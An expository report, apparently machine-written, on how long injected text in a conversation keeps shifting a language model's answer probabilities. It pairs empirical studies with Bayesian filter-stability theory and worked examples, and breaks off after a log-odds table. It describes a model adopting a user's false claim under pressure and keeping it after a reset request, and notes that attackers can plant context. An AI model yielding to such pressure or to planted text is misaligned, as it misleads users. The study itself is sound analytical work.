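# How long an injected context persists in a sequence model's beliefs

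## What does it mean for a context to persist in a model's beliefs?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models, and the surrounding software normally gives the model the whole conversation again before every reply. A sentence near the beginning can therefore still affect an answer many turns later, whether a developer, a user or an attacker put it there. Experiments can measure how long that influence lasts. Filter stability theory, a part of probability theory, addresses the closely related question of when the beliefs of a reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule eventually stop depending on its starting belief, and when they never do.

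*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a model whether toads are frogs, and the model picks the correct option, that toads are technically frogs. In a second conversation, the user first insists that toads and frogs are different species, and the model answers accordingly. The user then tells it to reset the conversation, ignore the earlier preference and answer only from factual knowledge, but the model picks the wrong option again. In this report, the *injected context* is the block of text whose later influence is being studied, here the user's insistence, and the *clean run* is the same conversation without it.

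### Tokens, contexts and beliefs

A model processes text in *tokens*, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model's trained parameters stay fixed throughout, so an early sentence can affect a late answer only through the input.

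The *context window* is all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, every message and document counts toward the window, and each reply becomes part of the next input. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. When a conversation outgrows the window, some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first, while others use *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts with a summary.

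Developers usually put their instructions in a *system prompt*, ahead of every message. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that, for Claude, these instructions take precedence over a user's message when the two conflict, and that developers can add new ones partway through a conversation. Appearing early is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an instruction to have authority.

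A model's *beliefs* here are the probabilities that its answers imply, given everything in its context. This use of the word does not imply inner experience. For a multiple-choice question, Shnaidman takes the probability of each option's letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. For longer answers, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, list candidate answers, none of which is the beginning of another, and compute the probability of each whole string. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, similarly define a belief shift as the change from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c), where x is a question, y a response and c the accumulated context. They leave open whether anything inside the model corresponds to this shift.

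Some philosophers require more than this. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) looks for an internal representation and judges it by accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains and use. There is evidence for the looser notion, though. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. They inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time; the results for weaker models were much worse. The probabilities that models stated outright were fairly good measures of the inferred number. The inferred beliefs also changed as a model reasoned, so it often makes sense to attribute a belief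 to a model together with its context. Questions about persistence concern beliefs in this sense.

### Text, probabilities and behaviour

An injected context can persist in three senses: its text is still in the input, the model's answer probabilities still differ from those in a run without it, or it still affects what the model outputs or does. Some of these hold without the others more often than one might expect.

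Text can remain in the input and have almost no effect on a model's beliefs. After the reset instruction in Shnaidman's experiments, two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, showed only small probability shifts on a benchmark of common misconceptions, although all of the user's pressure was still in the input. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, argue that repeated assertions do not accumulate as evidence, so for some questions even unlimited repetition does not change the prediction. Persistence also depends on the kind of text. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted several kinds in Llama-3.1-8B and checked its replies ten turns later. Planted preferences still showed in all of the replies and false facts in none, while the share showing persona instructions had fallen from 90 to 10 percent.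 Each rate comes from ten trials, and Wang examined only the replies, so the test could have missed a small shift in the underlying probabilities.

A context can shift a model's probabilities without changing its most probable answer. For example, putting the sentence "The official language of Brazil is French" before a question about Brazil's official language might raise the probability of French from 1 to 40 percent and lower that of Portuguese from 97 to 55 (these numbers are invented). A program that always takes the most probable answer would output Portuguese with or without the added sentence. Nguyen and colleagues ran 500 questions of this type on a Qwen model and found cases where the context substantially raised the probability of the answer it supported without making it the top one, so checking only the top answer would have shown no effect.

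A context can also change a model's stated answers and its actions by different amounts. Geng and colleagues had models debate for ten rounds, after which GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and its choice of action in 40.6 percent. After a research task on political topics, actions changed more often than stated positions (9.9 percent versus 1.7 percent). A before-and-after comparison does not separate the context's effect from the ordinary variation between two samples, so the smaller figures call for some caution.

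A model's behaviour can stay changed even after the injected text has left its context. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model its own output for 30 steps, inserted a passage partway through and kept only the latest 12,000 characters, which usually pushed the passage out before the end. At the largest dose, about 67 percent of runs finished in a different cluster of outputs from a paired run without the passage. Two runs with nothing injected differed about 35 percent of the time. The extra 32 points most likely come from the model's own writing, since the passage had shaped the replies that followed it and those replies stayed in the loop.

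A summary can also preserve part of what earlier turns contributed after those turns are deleted. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message of 180 real conversations with the full history, with no history, and with a summary of at most 160 words. Without the history, 44.7 percent of answers differed from the full-history answers in a way that could change what the user does, compared with 30.8 percent with the summary. The model generated only one random sample per condition for each conversation, so an unknown share of both figures is noise.

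### The persistence gap

To put a number on an influence, ask the same question k turns after the injection in both runs and write down the model's probability for each possible answer a. The *persistence gap* is the total variation distance between the two lists:

$$D(k)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\,p_k^{\text{injected}}(a)-p_k^{\text{clean}}(a)\,\right|$$

The total variation distance runs from 0, when the two runs give every answer the same probability, to 1, when they share no answer. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two runs give to the same set of answers. Suppose the clean run gives 0.80 to "toads are technically frogs", 0.15 to "different species" and 0.05 to everything else, and the run with the insistent user gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The absolute differences are 0.35, 0.35 and 0, and half their sum is 0.35. Shnaidman's measure, the probability of the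 pushed wrong answer minus its clean-run probability, is also 0.35 here. Its sign shows whether the wrong answer became more or less likely, but it doesn't measure shifts in probability among the other answers.

An experimenter can build the pair in two ways. Holding the later turns fixed isolates the direct effect of the injected text, because the inputs differ only in that block. Letting each run generate its own replies also includes the text's effect on the intervening conversation, but it adds noise, and Kaplanski's 35 percent is a measure of how much. A study that uses the second method needs to compare clean runs with other clean runs before anyone can interpret the gap between injected and clean runs.

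The simplest curve that allows for both fading and staying is

$$D(k)=a\,r^{k}+c,\qquad 0<r<1.$$

Here a is the size of the decaying part at the moment of injection, r is the fraction of it that survives each turn, and c is the *residual floor*, the part that does not decay however long the conversation runs. The *half-life* is the number of turns in which the decaying part falls by half, ln 2 / ln(1/r). The variable k can count tokens instead of turns. With the invented values a = 0.40, r = 0.80 and c = 0.10, the half-life is 3.1 turns and the gap develops like this:

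| Turns since injection | Decaying part | Persistence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.231 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

The whole gap takes longer to halve, about 4.4 turns, because the floor does not shrink. *Wash-out* means that the influence fades and the beliefs move back toward those of the clean run. *Lock-in* means that the influence stays or grows. When *a* is negative, the gap grows toward *c*.

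A floor is harder to identify in real data than the table suggests. A curve that also starts at 0.50 but has no floor and loses 14 percent per turn stays within about 0.014 of the tabulated curve through turn 5, so the two would be hard to distinguish in a five-turn experiment. By turn 20 the curve without a floor has dropped to 0.02, while the tabulated one is at 0.105. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) faces this problem with a trait passed down through generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. The study fits curves with and without a floor to ten data points and presents the floor as a hypothesis, partly because the points depend on one another.

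Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, take another route to the same shape. They regress the change in divergence from one turn to the next on its current level. If the curve above holds, then

$$D(k+1)-D(k)=-(1-r)\,\bigl(D(k)-c\bigr),$$

a falling straight line that crosses zero at the floor. For the model LLaMA-3.1-8B they estimate a resting level of 20.4, and 17.6 when the experimenters insert reminders of the goal. (Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has no upper limit.) They compare each model with GPT-4.1 and not with a clean run of itself, however, so the level includes ordinary differences between two models. Random scatter around a flat line also produces a negative slope, which makes the slope weak evidence for a restoring force.

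Published half-lives vary widely with what a study measures. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) estimates that in dialogues between people and chatbots, the human's influence on the chatbot halves in 0.46 turns and the chatbot's influence on the human in 0.81. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measures persistence over tens of thousands of tokens. A user profile at first raised a model's rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The effect was 3.87 points after 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation, and 1.82 points after the same amount of conversation that fit the profile. If the effect decays to zero, these figures imply half-lives of about 38,000 and 17,000 tokens, but two measurements cannot show whether it levels off above zero. The drop to 1.82 points may also occur because conversation that fits the profile supplies the same information, so that the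 run without the profile catches up, rather than because the model forgets the profile.

### A hidden persona and a Bayesian filter

Filter stability theory studies the same kind of gap in a setting simple enough for proofs. Imagine that a hidden persona writes the replies in a conversation. It is either formal or joking, it may change between turns, and an observer sees only the replies. This is a *hidden Markov model*: an unseen state changes at random from step to step and emits a visible observation at each step. Mehta (2026), in *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models*, specifies such a model with two tables of probabilities. A(x, x′) is the chance that persona x gives way to persona x′, and H(x, z) is the chance that persona x emits reply z. With μ for the probabilities of the first persona, a whole history has probability

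$$P(x_0,\dots,x_T,z_1,\dots,z_T)=\mu(x_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}A(x_{t-1},x_t)\,H(x_{t-1},z_t).$$

The observer wants the current persona's probabilities, π, given the replies so far. The *Bayesian filter* is the rule that updates them after each reply:

$$\pi_{t+1}(x')=\frac{\sum_x \pi_t(x)\,H(x,z_{t+1})\,A(x,x')}{\sum_x \pi_t(x)\,H(x,z_{t+1})}$$

The update multiplies each persona's probability by how likely that persona was to produce the reply, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and then allows for a change of persona.

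Suppose the joking persona jokes in 60 percent of its replies and the formal one in 10 percent, with a 5 percent chance of switching persona after each reply. One observer has read a system prompt announcing a joker and gives the joking persona a probability of 0.90. Another hasn't read it and gives 0.10. After both see a reply without a joke, their probabilities fall to 0.77 and 0.09. After a second such reply, they are 0.59 and 0.09. The difference between their beliefs has shrunk from 0.80 to 0.68 to 0.50, but their forecasts of a joke in the next reply now differ by only 0.25. An experimenter studying a language model sees the equivalent of these forecasts, because the persistence gap compares the model's answers, not its hidden states.

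The system prompt in this example only sets the starting belief, and the replies gradually reduce its influence. Other choices of A and H would change the outcome. The filter stability question is whether two Bayesian filters that start from different beliefs and receive the same observations converge as the observations accumulate.

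## When does a Bayesian filter forget its starting belief?

Suppose two observers know the transition table A and the emission table H of a hidden Markov model and see the same observations. The first observer's starting belief, μ, is correct, in the sense that the model really picks its first hidden state with these probabilities. The second observer starts from a different belief, ν. After t observations they hold the beliefs $\pi_t^{\mu}$ and $\pi_t^{\nu}$ about the current hidden state. The filter is *stable* if the total variation distance between the two beliefs goes to zero on average:

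$$\mathbb{E}^{\mu}\Bigl[\tfrac12\sum_x\bigl|\pi_t^{\mu}(x)-\pi_t^{\nu}(x)\bigr|\Bigr]\longrightarrow 0\qquad (t\to\infty).$$

The average is over the observation sequences that the model produces from the correct start. Mehta uses a stricter measure, the χ²-divergence, which divides each squared difference by $\pi_t^{\nu}(x)$ before adding them up. It becomes large when the second observer gives a tiny probability to a state to which the first gives a substantial one. If the χ²-divergence goes to zero, so does the total variation distance.

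In a stable filter, the two beliefs get closer and closer together, but neither has to settle down. Both keep moving if the hidden state keeps changing.

### Merging of opinions

Evidence alone can never raise a probability of zero, since Bayes' rule only multiplies it. If the hidden state never changes and ν gives the true state zero probability, the second observer cannot recover. If the state can change, the observer may recover, because each transition puts some probability back on the states it can reach. Van Handel (2008) notes in *Discrete Time Nonlinear Filters with Informative Observations Are Stable* that his theorem covers any two starting beliefs when any state can follow any other and the noise allows every observation.

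Other theorems need a condition on the starting beliefs. Chigansky and Liptser (2004), in *Stability of Nonlinear Filters in Nonmixing Case*, require ν to give a positive probability to every state that μ does, which keeps the second observer from excluding the truth. Mehta also requires the reverse, so that it doesn't matter which observer is right.

Van Handel (2009) recounts a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins in *Uniform Observability of Hidden Markov Models and Filter Stability for Unstable Signals*. Two people have different opinions about a process but agree on which events can and cannot occur. If both update by Bayes' rule on the same data, their forecasts of the entire future converge in total variation distance. The theorem assumes nothing else about the process.

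For finitely many hidden states, a short calculation shows why at least the forecasts of the next observation must converge. Let c be the largest value of μ(x)/ν(x). Each observer's probability for a sequence of observations is an average over the possible starting states, so the second observer's probability for any sequence is at least 1/c times the first observer's. The logarithm of the ratio between the two therefore never exceeds ln c, however long the sequence is. This logarithm is also the sum of the log-ratios of the one-step forecasts, and the average of each of those is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. Writing $p_t$ for an observer's forecast of the next observation after t observations, we get

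$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}^{\mu}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_t^{\mu}\,\|\,p_t^{\nu})\bigr]\le\ln c .$$

An infinite sum of non-negative terms is finite only if the terms go to zero. For the observers who gave the joking persona probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, c is 9 and the total is at most 2.2. The bound limits the total disagreement but not when it occurs. Two observers may make the same forecasts for a thousand steps before the process first reaches a point where their beliefs lead to different ones.

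Filter stability requires different starting beliefs to lead to agreement about the hidden state. Agreement about future observations is not enough, because different beliefs about the state can produce identical forecasts. Van Handel's 2008 paper describes two mechanisms that one would expect to produce stability. The hidden state may lose its dependence on where it started, or the observations may make the starting belief obsolete.

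### When the hidden state mixes

We start with a model in which any hidden state can follow any other in one step. Let σ₋ and σ₊ be the smallest and largest entries of A. The following argument is from Douc, Moulines and Ritov (2007), *Forgetting of the initial condition for the filter*, restricted to finitely many states.

Fix a sequence of n observations and ask how the hidden state moves, given all of them. If it is in state x at step k, the probability that it goes to x′ is

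$$F_k(x,x')=\frac{A(x,x')\,w_k(x')}{\sum_u A(x,u)\,w_k(u)},$$

where $w_k(x')$ is the probability of the remaining observations if the next state is x′. (The probability that x emits its own observation appears above and below the line and cancels.) Replacing A by σ₋ in the numerator and by σ₊ in the denominator can only make the fraction smaller, so

$$F_k(x,x')\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_-}{\sigma_+}\cdot\frac{w_k(x')}{\sum_u w_k(u)} .$$

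The last fraction is a probability distribution over x′ that does not depend on x. So from any state x, the process draws its next state from this same distribution with probability at least σ₋/σ₊.

Now run two copies of the process, one for each observer's starting belief. At every step, flip a coin that comes up heads with probability σ₋/σ₊. On heads, both copies take the same next state from the common distribution, and from then on they move together. On tails, each copy moves separately, with probabilities adjusted so that its overall behaviour is still correct. The chance that the copies have not met after n steps is at most (1 − σ₋/σ₊)ⁿ. The distance between the two beliefs can't be larger than this chance, which gives

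$$\tfrac12\sum_x\bigl|\pi_n^{\mu}(x)-\pi_n^{\nu}(x)\bigr|\ \le\ \Bigl(1-\frac{\sigma_-}{\sigma_+}\Bigr)^{n}.$$

For instance, if the transition probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.4, the factor is 0.75, and after ten observations the distance is at most 0.056. For the two personas, which switch 5 percent of the time, the bound halves about every 13 turns. This bound is a worst case, and the beliefs in that example converged much faster.

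The bound starts at 1 rather than at the initial distance between the beliefs because a single observation can push two beliefs further apart before the transitions bring them together. More usefully, the bound holds for every sequence of observations, including one from a source that works quite differently from the model. A filter that mixes in this way therefore forgets its starting belief even when its assumptions about the data are wrong, whereas the merging theorem requires the data to come from the process that one of the observers assumes.

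The weakness of the bound is that a single impossible transition makes σ₋ zero and the factor 1. Chigansky and Liptser replace σ₋ by an average. Let m(x) be the share of time that the hidden state spends in x in the long run, and define

$$\lambda=\sum_x m(x)\,\min_{x'}A(x,x').$$

If λ is positive and ν gives every state a positive probability, the distance eventually shrinks at an exponential rate of at least λ/σ₊ per step, again for any type of observation. For an ergodic chain in which every state keeps recurring, this requires only one state from which the process can move to any state, including itself, in a single step. Each visit to that state reduces the influence of the start, because the process can jump anywhere from there.

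### When the observations correct the error

A hidden state that never changes does not mix, so any forgetting must come from the observations. Van Handel (2007), in *Observability and Nonlinear Filtering*, calls a model *observable* if two different starting beliefs never lead to the same distribution of observation sequences. He proves that, for finite state spaces and more generally for compact ones, observability makes the filter stable even if the hidden state is not ergodic, provided ν gives positive probability to every event that μ does.

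The finite case needs only the merging theorem and some linear algebra. For each possible string s of future observations, let $f_s(x)$ be the probability of s when the hidden state is now x. An observer with belief π gives the string a probability of $\sum_x\pi(x)f_s(x)$. The model is observable exactly when the functions $f_s$, taken together, span all functions of the hidden state. With d states, as Mehta shows, strings of up to d − 1 observations are enough to check this. In an observable model one can therefore find numbers $c_s$ that combine the functions $f_s$ into one that equals 1 in state i and 0 in every other state. Applying the same combination to the two observers' beliefs gives

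$$\pi_t^{\mu}(i)-\pi_t^{\nu}(i)=\sum_s c_s\Bigl[\sum_x\pi_t^{\mu}(x)f_s(x)-\sum_x\pi_t^{\nu}(x)f_s(x)\Bigr].$$

Each bracket is a difference between two forecasts, which goes to zero by the merging theorem. The beliefs about state i must then converge too.

The numbers $c_s$ determine how closely two observers' forecasts must agree before their beliefs do. If one persona jokes in 60 percent of its replies and another in 10 percent, the difference in belief is twice the difference in forecast. If the rates are 12 and 10 percent, the factor is fifty. The model is still observable and the filter is still stable, but two observers whose forecasts differ by only 0.01 could hold beliefs that are 0.5 apart.

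Van Handel's 2007 theorem gives no rate, and his 2008 paper contains an example in which forgetting is slow. The hidden state is a fixed real number, and each observation is that number plus random noise with a variance of 1. The two observers start from normal distributions with means α and β and the same variance σ². After n observations, their means differ by

$$\frac{|\beta-\alpha|}{1+n\sigma^2}.$$

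With σ² = 1, the difference falls to 1/11 of its original size after 10 observations, 1/21 after 20 and 1/41 after 40. Each halving takes about twice as many observations as the last. The filter eventually forgets its starting belief, but the decay has no fixed half-life. The curve $a\,r^k+c$ would fit it badly because, over a limited range, the slow tail looks like a nonzero floor.

That paper's main theorem covers observations that are a noisy and possibly distorted version of the hidden state. If the observation would determine the state were there no noise, then the filter is stable under mild conditions on the noise, however the hidden state behaves. The noise can be arbitrarily strong, whereas earlier proofs for non-ergodic hidden states required a high enough signal-to-noise ratio. *Forgetting of the Initial Distribution for Non-Ergodic Hidden Markov Chains* (Gassiat, Landelle and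 Moulines, 2008) also covers hidden states that wander without limit, such as random walks. Its result requires that each observation make all states outside some limited region relatively unlikely, and that transitions between such regions depend only weakly on the exact state. Like the mixing bound, this result can hold when the data do not come from the assumed model.

Observability alone does not guarantee that a filter forgets its starting belief when the state space is unbounded. In an example from van Handel's 2009 paper, the hidden quantity X grows exponentially from an unknown start, and the observer sees 1/X plus noise. The model is observable because different starting beliefs lead to different predicted observations. But the signal shrinks so quickly that even an infinite run of observations carries only a finite amount of information about the start, so part of the initial disagreement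 remains. Forgetting requires evidence to keep arriving at a useful strength, which happens automatically in an observable model with finitely many states.

Many models are only partly observable, meaning that some different starting beliefs predict the same observations. The differences μ − ν between starting beliefs that predict the same observations span a space N, which contains everything about the start that the observations cannot reveal. Each transition maps a difference in N to another difference in N. The model is *detectable* if repeated transitions shrink these differences to zero, which means that the transposed transition matrix Aᵀ restricted to N has only eigenvalues of size below 1. Observable models are detectable because N contains only zero, and ergodic models are detectable because repeated transitions shrink all differences to zero.

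### Kaijser's counterexample

Douc and colleagues show that a Bayesian filter can fail to forget its starting belief even when the hidden state has no memory. Their result refutes the argument that one of the two mechanisms must always work: either the observations are informative, and the observer learns the hidden state from them, or they are uninformative, and the hidden state moves by itself and loses its dependence on the start. In the counterexample, the hidden state is a series of independent fair coin tosses, and each observation shows only whether the latest toss matches the one before. An observer who is sure that the first toss was heads can work out every later toss, and so can one who is sure it was tails, but the two will disagree about every toss.

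A four-state example that Kaijser published in 1975 has the same flaw in a standard hidden Markov model. In Mehta's version, each row below holds one state's row of A, followed by its row of H:

| Current state | A: to 1 | A: to 2 | A: to 3 | A: to 4 | H: emits 0 | H: emits 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |

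The four states form a ring. At each step the process stays where it is or moves one place forward, each with probability one half. States 1 and 3 always emit a 0, and states 2 and 4 always emit a 1. The chain is ergodic, so without observations its distribution approaches one quarter for each state from any start.

Suppose the first observation is a 0. The process was then in state 1 or 3, and the first observer gives state 1 the probability p = μ(1)/(μ(1) + μ(3)). After the random move, this observer's belief in the four states is

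$$\Bigl(\tfrac p2,\ \tfrac p2,\ \tfrac{1-p}2,\ \tfrac{1-p}2\Bigr).$$

If the next observation is another 0, states 2 and 4 are ruled out, and the observer again assigns probability p to state 1 and 1 − p to state 3. If it is a 1, states 1 and 3 are ruled out, and the observer assigns p to state 2 and 1 − p to state 4. In both cases, the value of p stays the same and only its position on the ring changes. The second observer's number q moves in the same way, so the distance between the two beliefs is |p − q| at every later step.

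With μ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and ν = (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3), the beliefs begin 0.4 apart. If the first observation is a 0, then p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, so the distance rises to 0.6 and stays there. If it is a 1, then p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, so the distance falls to 0.2 and stays there.

Without observations, the chain forgets its starting state because the number of moves is unknown. Here, every change from 0 to 1 or back reveals a move, so the observer can count them. But the observations give no information about whether the process started in a given state or the opposite one. From the second observation on, both observers give 0 and 1 equal probability, as the merging theorem permits, so their disagreement can't be detected from their forecasts alone.

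Now let each state emit the wrong symbol with a small probability ε, which makes every entry of H positive. The observations still say nothing about which side of the ring the process is on, but the observer can no longer count the moves reliably. After the first step, both observers always give states 1 and 3 a combined probability of one half, so the start can only survive in the differences a = π(1) − π(3) and b = π(2) − π(4). An observed 0 changes them to

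$$a'=(1-\varepsilon)a-\varepsilon b,\qquad b'=(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b,$$

and an observed 1 does the same with ε and 1 − ε exchanged. The two symbols are equally likely. Squaring, adding and averaging over them gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[a'^2+b'^2\bigr]=\bigl((1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2\bigr)\,(a^2+b^2).$$

The update is linear, so the same equation holds when a and b stand for the differences between the two observers' values. When ε = 0, the factor is 1 and the disagreement does not fade. For any ε between 0 and 1, the factor is less than 1 and the disagreement shrinks geometrically. The root-mean-square disagreement halves every 69 steps if one symbol in a hundred is wrong, every 7 steps if one in ten is wrong, and every 2 steps if the symbols are completely random. Less accurate observations make the filter forget its starting belief faster here because they interfere less with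 the mixing of the chain.

Changing the transitions can also make the filter forget its starting belief. If state 1 could jump to each of the four states with probability one quarter, Chigansky and Liptser's condition would apply even with error-free symbols. The process would spend a quarter of its time in state 1, so λ would be 1/16, and with σ₊ = 1/2 the disagreement would eventually halve at least every 5.5 steps. Kaijser's example is fragile and depends on observations that track every move without error.

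### Mehta's three conditions

Mehta's paper brings these cases under one proof. For finitely many states and observations, and for starting beliefs that exclude the same states, it shows that the filter is stable if at least one of the following holds:

- The hidden state is ergodic and every emission probability is positive.
- The model is observable.
- The model is detectable and every emission probability is positive.

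Kaijser's ring shows that the positive emission probabilities are essential. The ring is ergodic and therefore detectable. Its observations cannot reveal differences between opposite states, but one transition shrinks those differences by a factor of about 0.71. That factor applies to beliefs averaged over all the ways the process might have moved. An observer who knows which moves took place does no averaging, so the differences do not shrink. An observable model does not need positive emission probabilities, because its forecasts determine the belief.

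The proof works backwards from a late time T. Let $\gamma_T(x)$ be the ratio $\pi_T^{\mu}(x)/\pi_T^{\nu}(x)$ between the two final beliefs, and let $y_0(x)$ be the average of this ratio at the final state, over all runs that start in x. Mehta shows that

$$\mathbb{E}^{\mu}\bigl[\chi^2(\pi_T^{\mu}\,|\,\pi_T^{\nu})\bigr]=\sum_x\bigl(\mu(x)-\nu(x)\bigr)\,y_0(x).$$

If $y_0$ is the same for every starting state, the right-hand side is zero, because μ and ν both sum to one. The remaining disagreement therefore depends on how much the starting state still affects the final ratio, and the variance of $y_0$ over starting states measures this.

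This variance can only fall going back from T towards the start. Mehta calls this fall the *dissipation*. It comes partly from the randomness of the hidden state's moves and partly from the randomness of the emissions. The total is bounded for all T because the ratio of the final beliefs always stays within a fixed range determined by the starting beliefs. A very long run must therefore contain stretches with almost no dissipation. The central lemma is that, under any of the three conditions, a long enough stretch can have no dissipation only if the variance is already zero. A limiting argument then shows that the variance at the start goes to zero as T grows. The emissions in Kaijser's ring have no randomness, so they never contribute to the dissipation and the lemma fails.

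Mehta also proves a converse: if zero dissipation implies zero variance for every time span, starting belief and final function, the model must be detectable. The lemma therefore can't hold in this generality under a weaker condition. Even in an undetectable model, two observers' beliefs can still merge if they differ only in what the observations reveal. In a 2007 paper, van Handel had already given a complete answer in terms of detectability for a related class of models, with finitely many states in continuous time and white-noise observations.

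To get rates, Mehta asks how small the dissipation over a window of τ steps can be relative to the variance that is left. If β(ρ) is the smallest possible ratio when the current belief is ρ, the variance shrinks over the window by at least the factor

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta(\rho)}=e^{-\kappa(\rho)\tau},\qquad \kappa(\rho)=\frac1\tau\ln\bigl(1+\beta(\rho)\bigr).$$

The rate κ depends on the current belief, which changes with every observation, so the total decay over a run depends on the sum of the rates. If that sum is certain to be infinite, the filter is stable. In any run where the sum stays finite, the belief approaches a set where the rate can drop to zero.

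An explicit rate is available when every emission probability is positive and some number of steps can take the process from any state to any other. No state's probability can then fall below a fixed minimum, which keeps κ above a positive value. When the hidden state is fixed, or confined to one of several groups of states, the observations push the probabilities of the wrong alternatives towards zero, so the argument yields no rate. Mehta leaves this case to future work. For any particular model, one can compute κ(ρ) numerically by solving an eigenvalue problem. In general, though, a proof that the filter eventually forgets its start gives little indication of whether this takes fifty observations or fifty thousand.

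If there are finitely many states and the starting beliefs assign zero probability to the same states, the results fit into a two-by-two table. Here "informative" means observable and "changing" means ergodic.

| | Observations informative | Observations not informative |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden state fixed** | Forgotten, because evidence about the one true state accumulates. | Not forgotten. States that produce the same observations keep their original relative odds for ever. |
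| **Hidden state changing** | Forgotten, even if some emission probabilities are zero. | Forgotten if every emission probability is positive. Otherwise the start can persist, as in Kaijser's ring. |

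## What does the theory predict for a conversation with a language model?

A Bayesian filter carries only its current belief from one observation to the next, so an injected context can affect later turns only through the belief it leaves behind. In Mehta's notation, the injected run starts from μ, its belief just after the injection, and the clean run starts from ν, its belief at the same point. If both runs then receive the same turns, we can use the stability theorems to determine whether the injection's effect fades.

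The strength of an injection is easiest to state in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities. Log-odds of 0 mean even odds, 2.2 means a probability of 0.90, and 4.6 means 0.99. Each new piece of text adds the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose each token of a 200-token system prompt, given the tokens before it, adds 0.1 on average to the log-odds of a joking persona. The whole prompt then adds 20, which turns even odds into about 485 million to one.

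### Two personas in log-odds

Take the joking and the formal persona again, and let e be the probability that the persona switches before each reply. (The exponential function appears as exp, to keep the two apart.) An observer who gave the joker a probability of p after the last reply gives it

$$p'=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

before the next one. For two observers with probabilities p and q, the constant e cancels:

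$$p'-q'=(1-2e)(p-q).$$

If the reply carries no evidence about the persona, this is the whole update. The gap is multiplied by 0.98 each turn when e = 0.01, so it halves about every 34 turns, and it never shrinks when e = 0.

When a reply does carry evidence, log-odds are more convenient. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives the odds after a possible switch, and taking the logarithm and adding the evidence E from reply n gives

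$$L_n=\ln\frac{(1-e)\exp(L_{n-1})+e}{e\exp(L_{n-1})+1-e}+E_n .$$

Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, derive this rule for both equal and unequal switching rates. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) labels its two terms "discounted prior belief" and "current evidence". Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, show how the discount depends on the strength of the belief. Near even odds, it multiplies the old log-odds by 1 − 2e. For strong beliefs, it caps them at ln((1 − e)/e), which is 4.6 for e = 0.01. With that e, even an observer who was certain of the persona a moment ago must allow a 1 percent chance that it has switched since, so the odds can't exceed 99 to 1.

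Now suppose the injection is worth 20 units, the clean run starts at even odds, and every reply carries 0.5 units of evidence against the joker. That rate is plausible for these personas because, with joke rates of 60 and 10 percent as before, a formal writer supplies 0.55 units per reply on average. The table shows the injected run's log-odds and the gap, which is the difference between the two runs' probabilities for the joker.

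| Replies seen | Log-odds, e = 0 | Gap, e = 0 | Log-odds, e = 0.01 | Gap, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.50 | 20.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 0.62 | 4.10 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 0.73 | 3.12 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 17.0 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 0.98 | −0.30 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.00 | −4.06 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 0.50 | −4.16 | 0.00 |
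| 50 | −5.0 | 0.01 | −4.16 | 0.00 |

With a fixed persona, the injected run takes 40 replies to return to even odds. If the persona can switch, the run passes even odds on the eighth reply, mostly because the first possible switch cuts the log-odds from 20 to 4.6. (If no switch could happen before the first reply, the run would pass even odds one turn later.) The log-odds then level off at −4.16, a 1.5 percent probability for the joker, where each reply's evidence offsets the discount.

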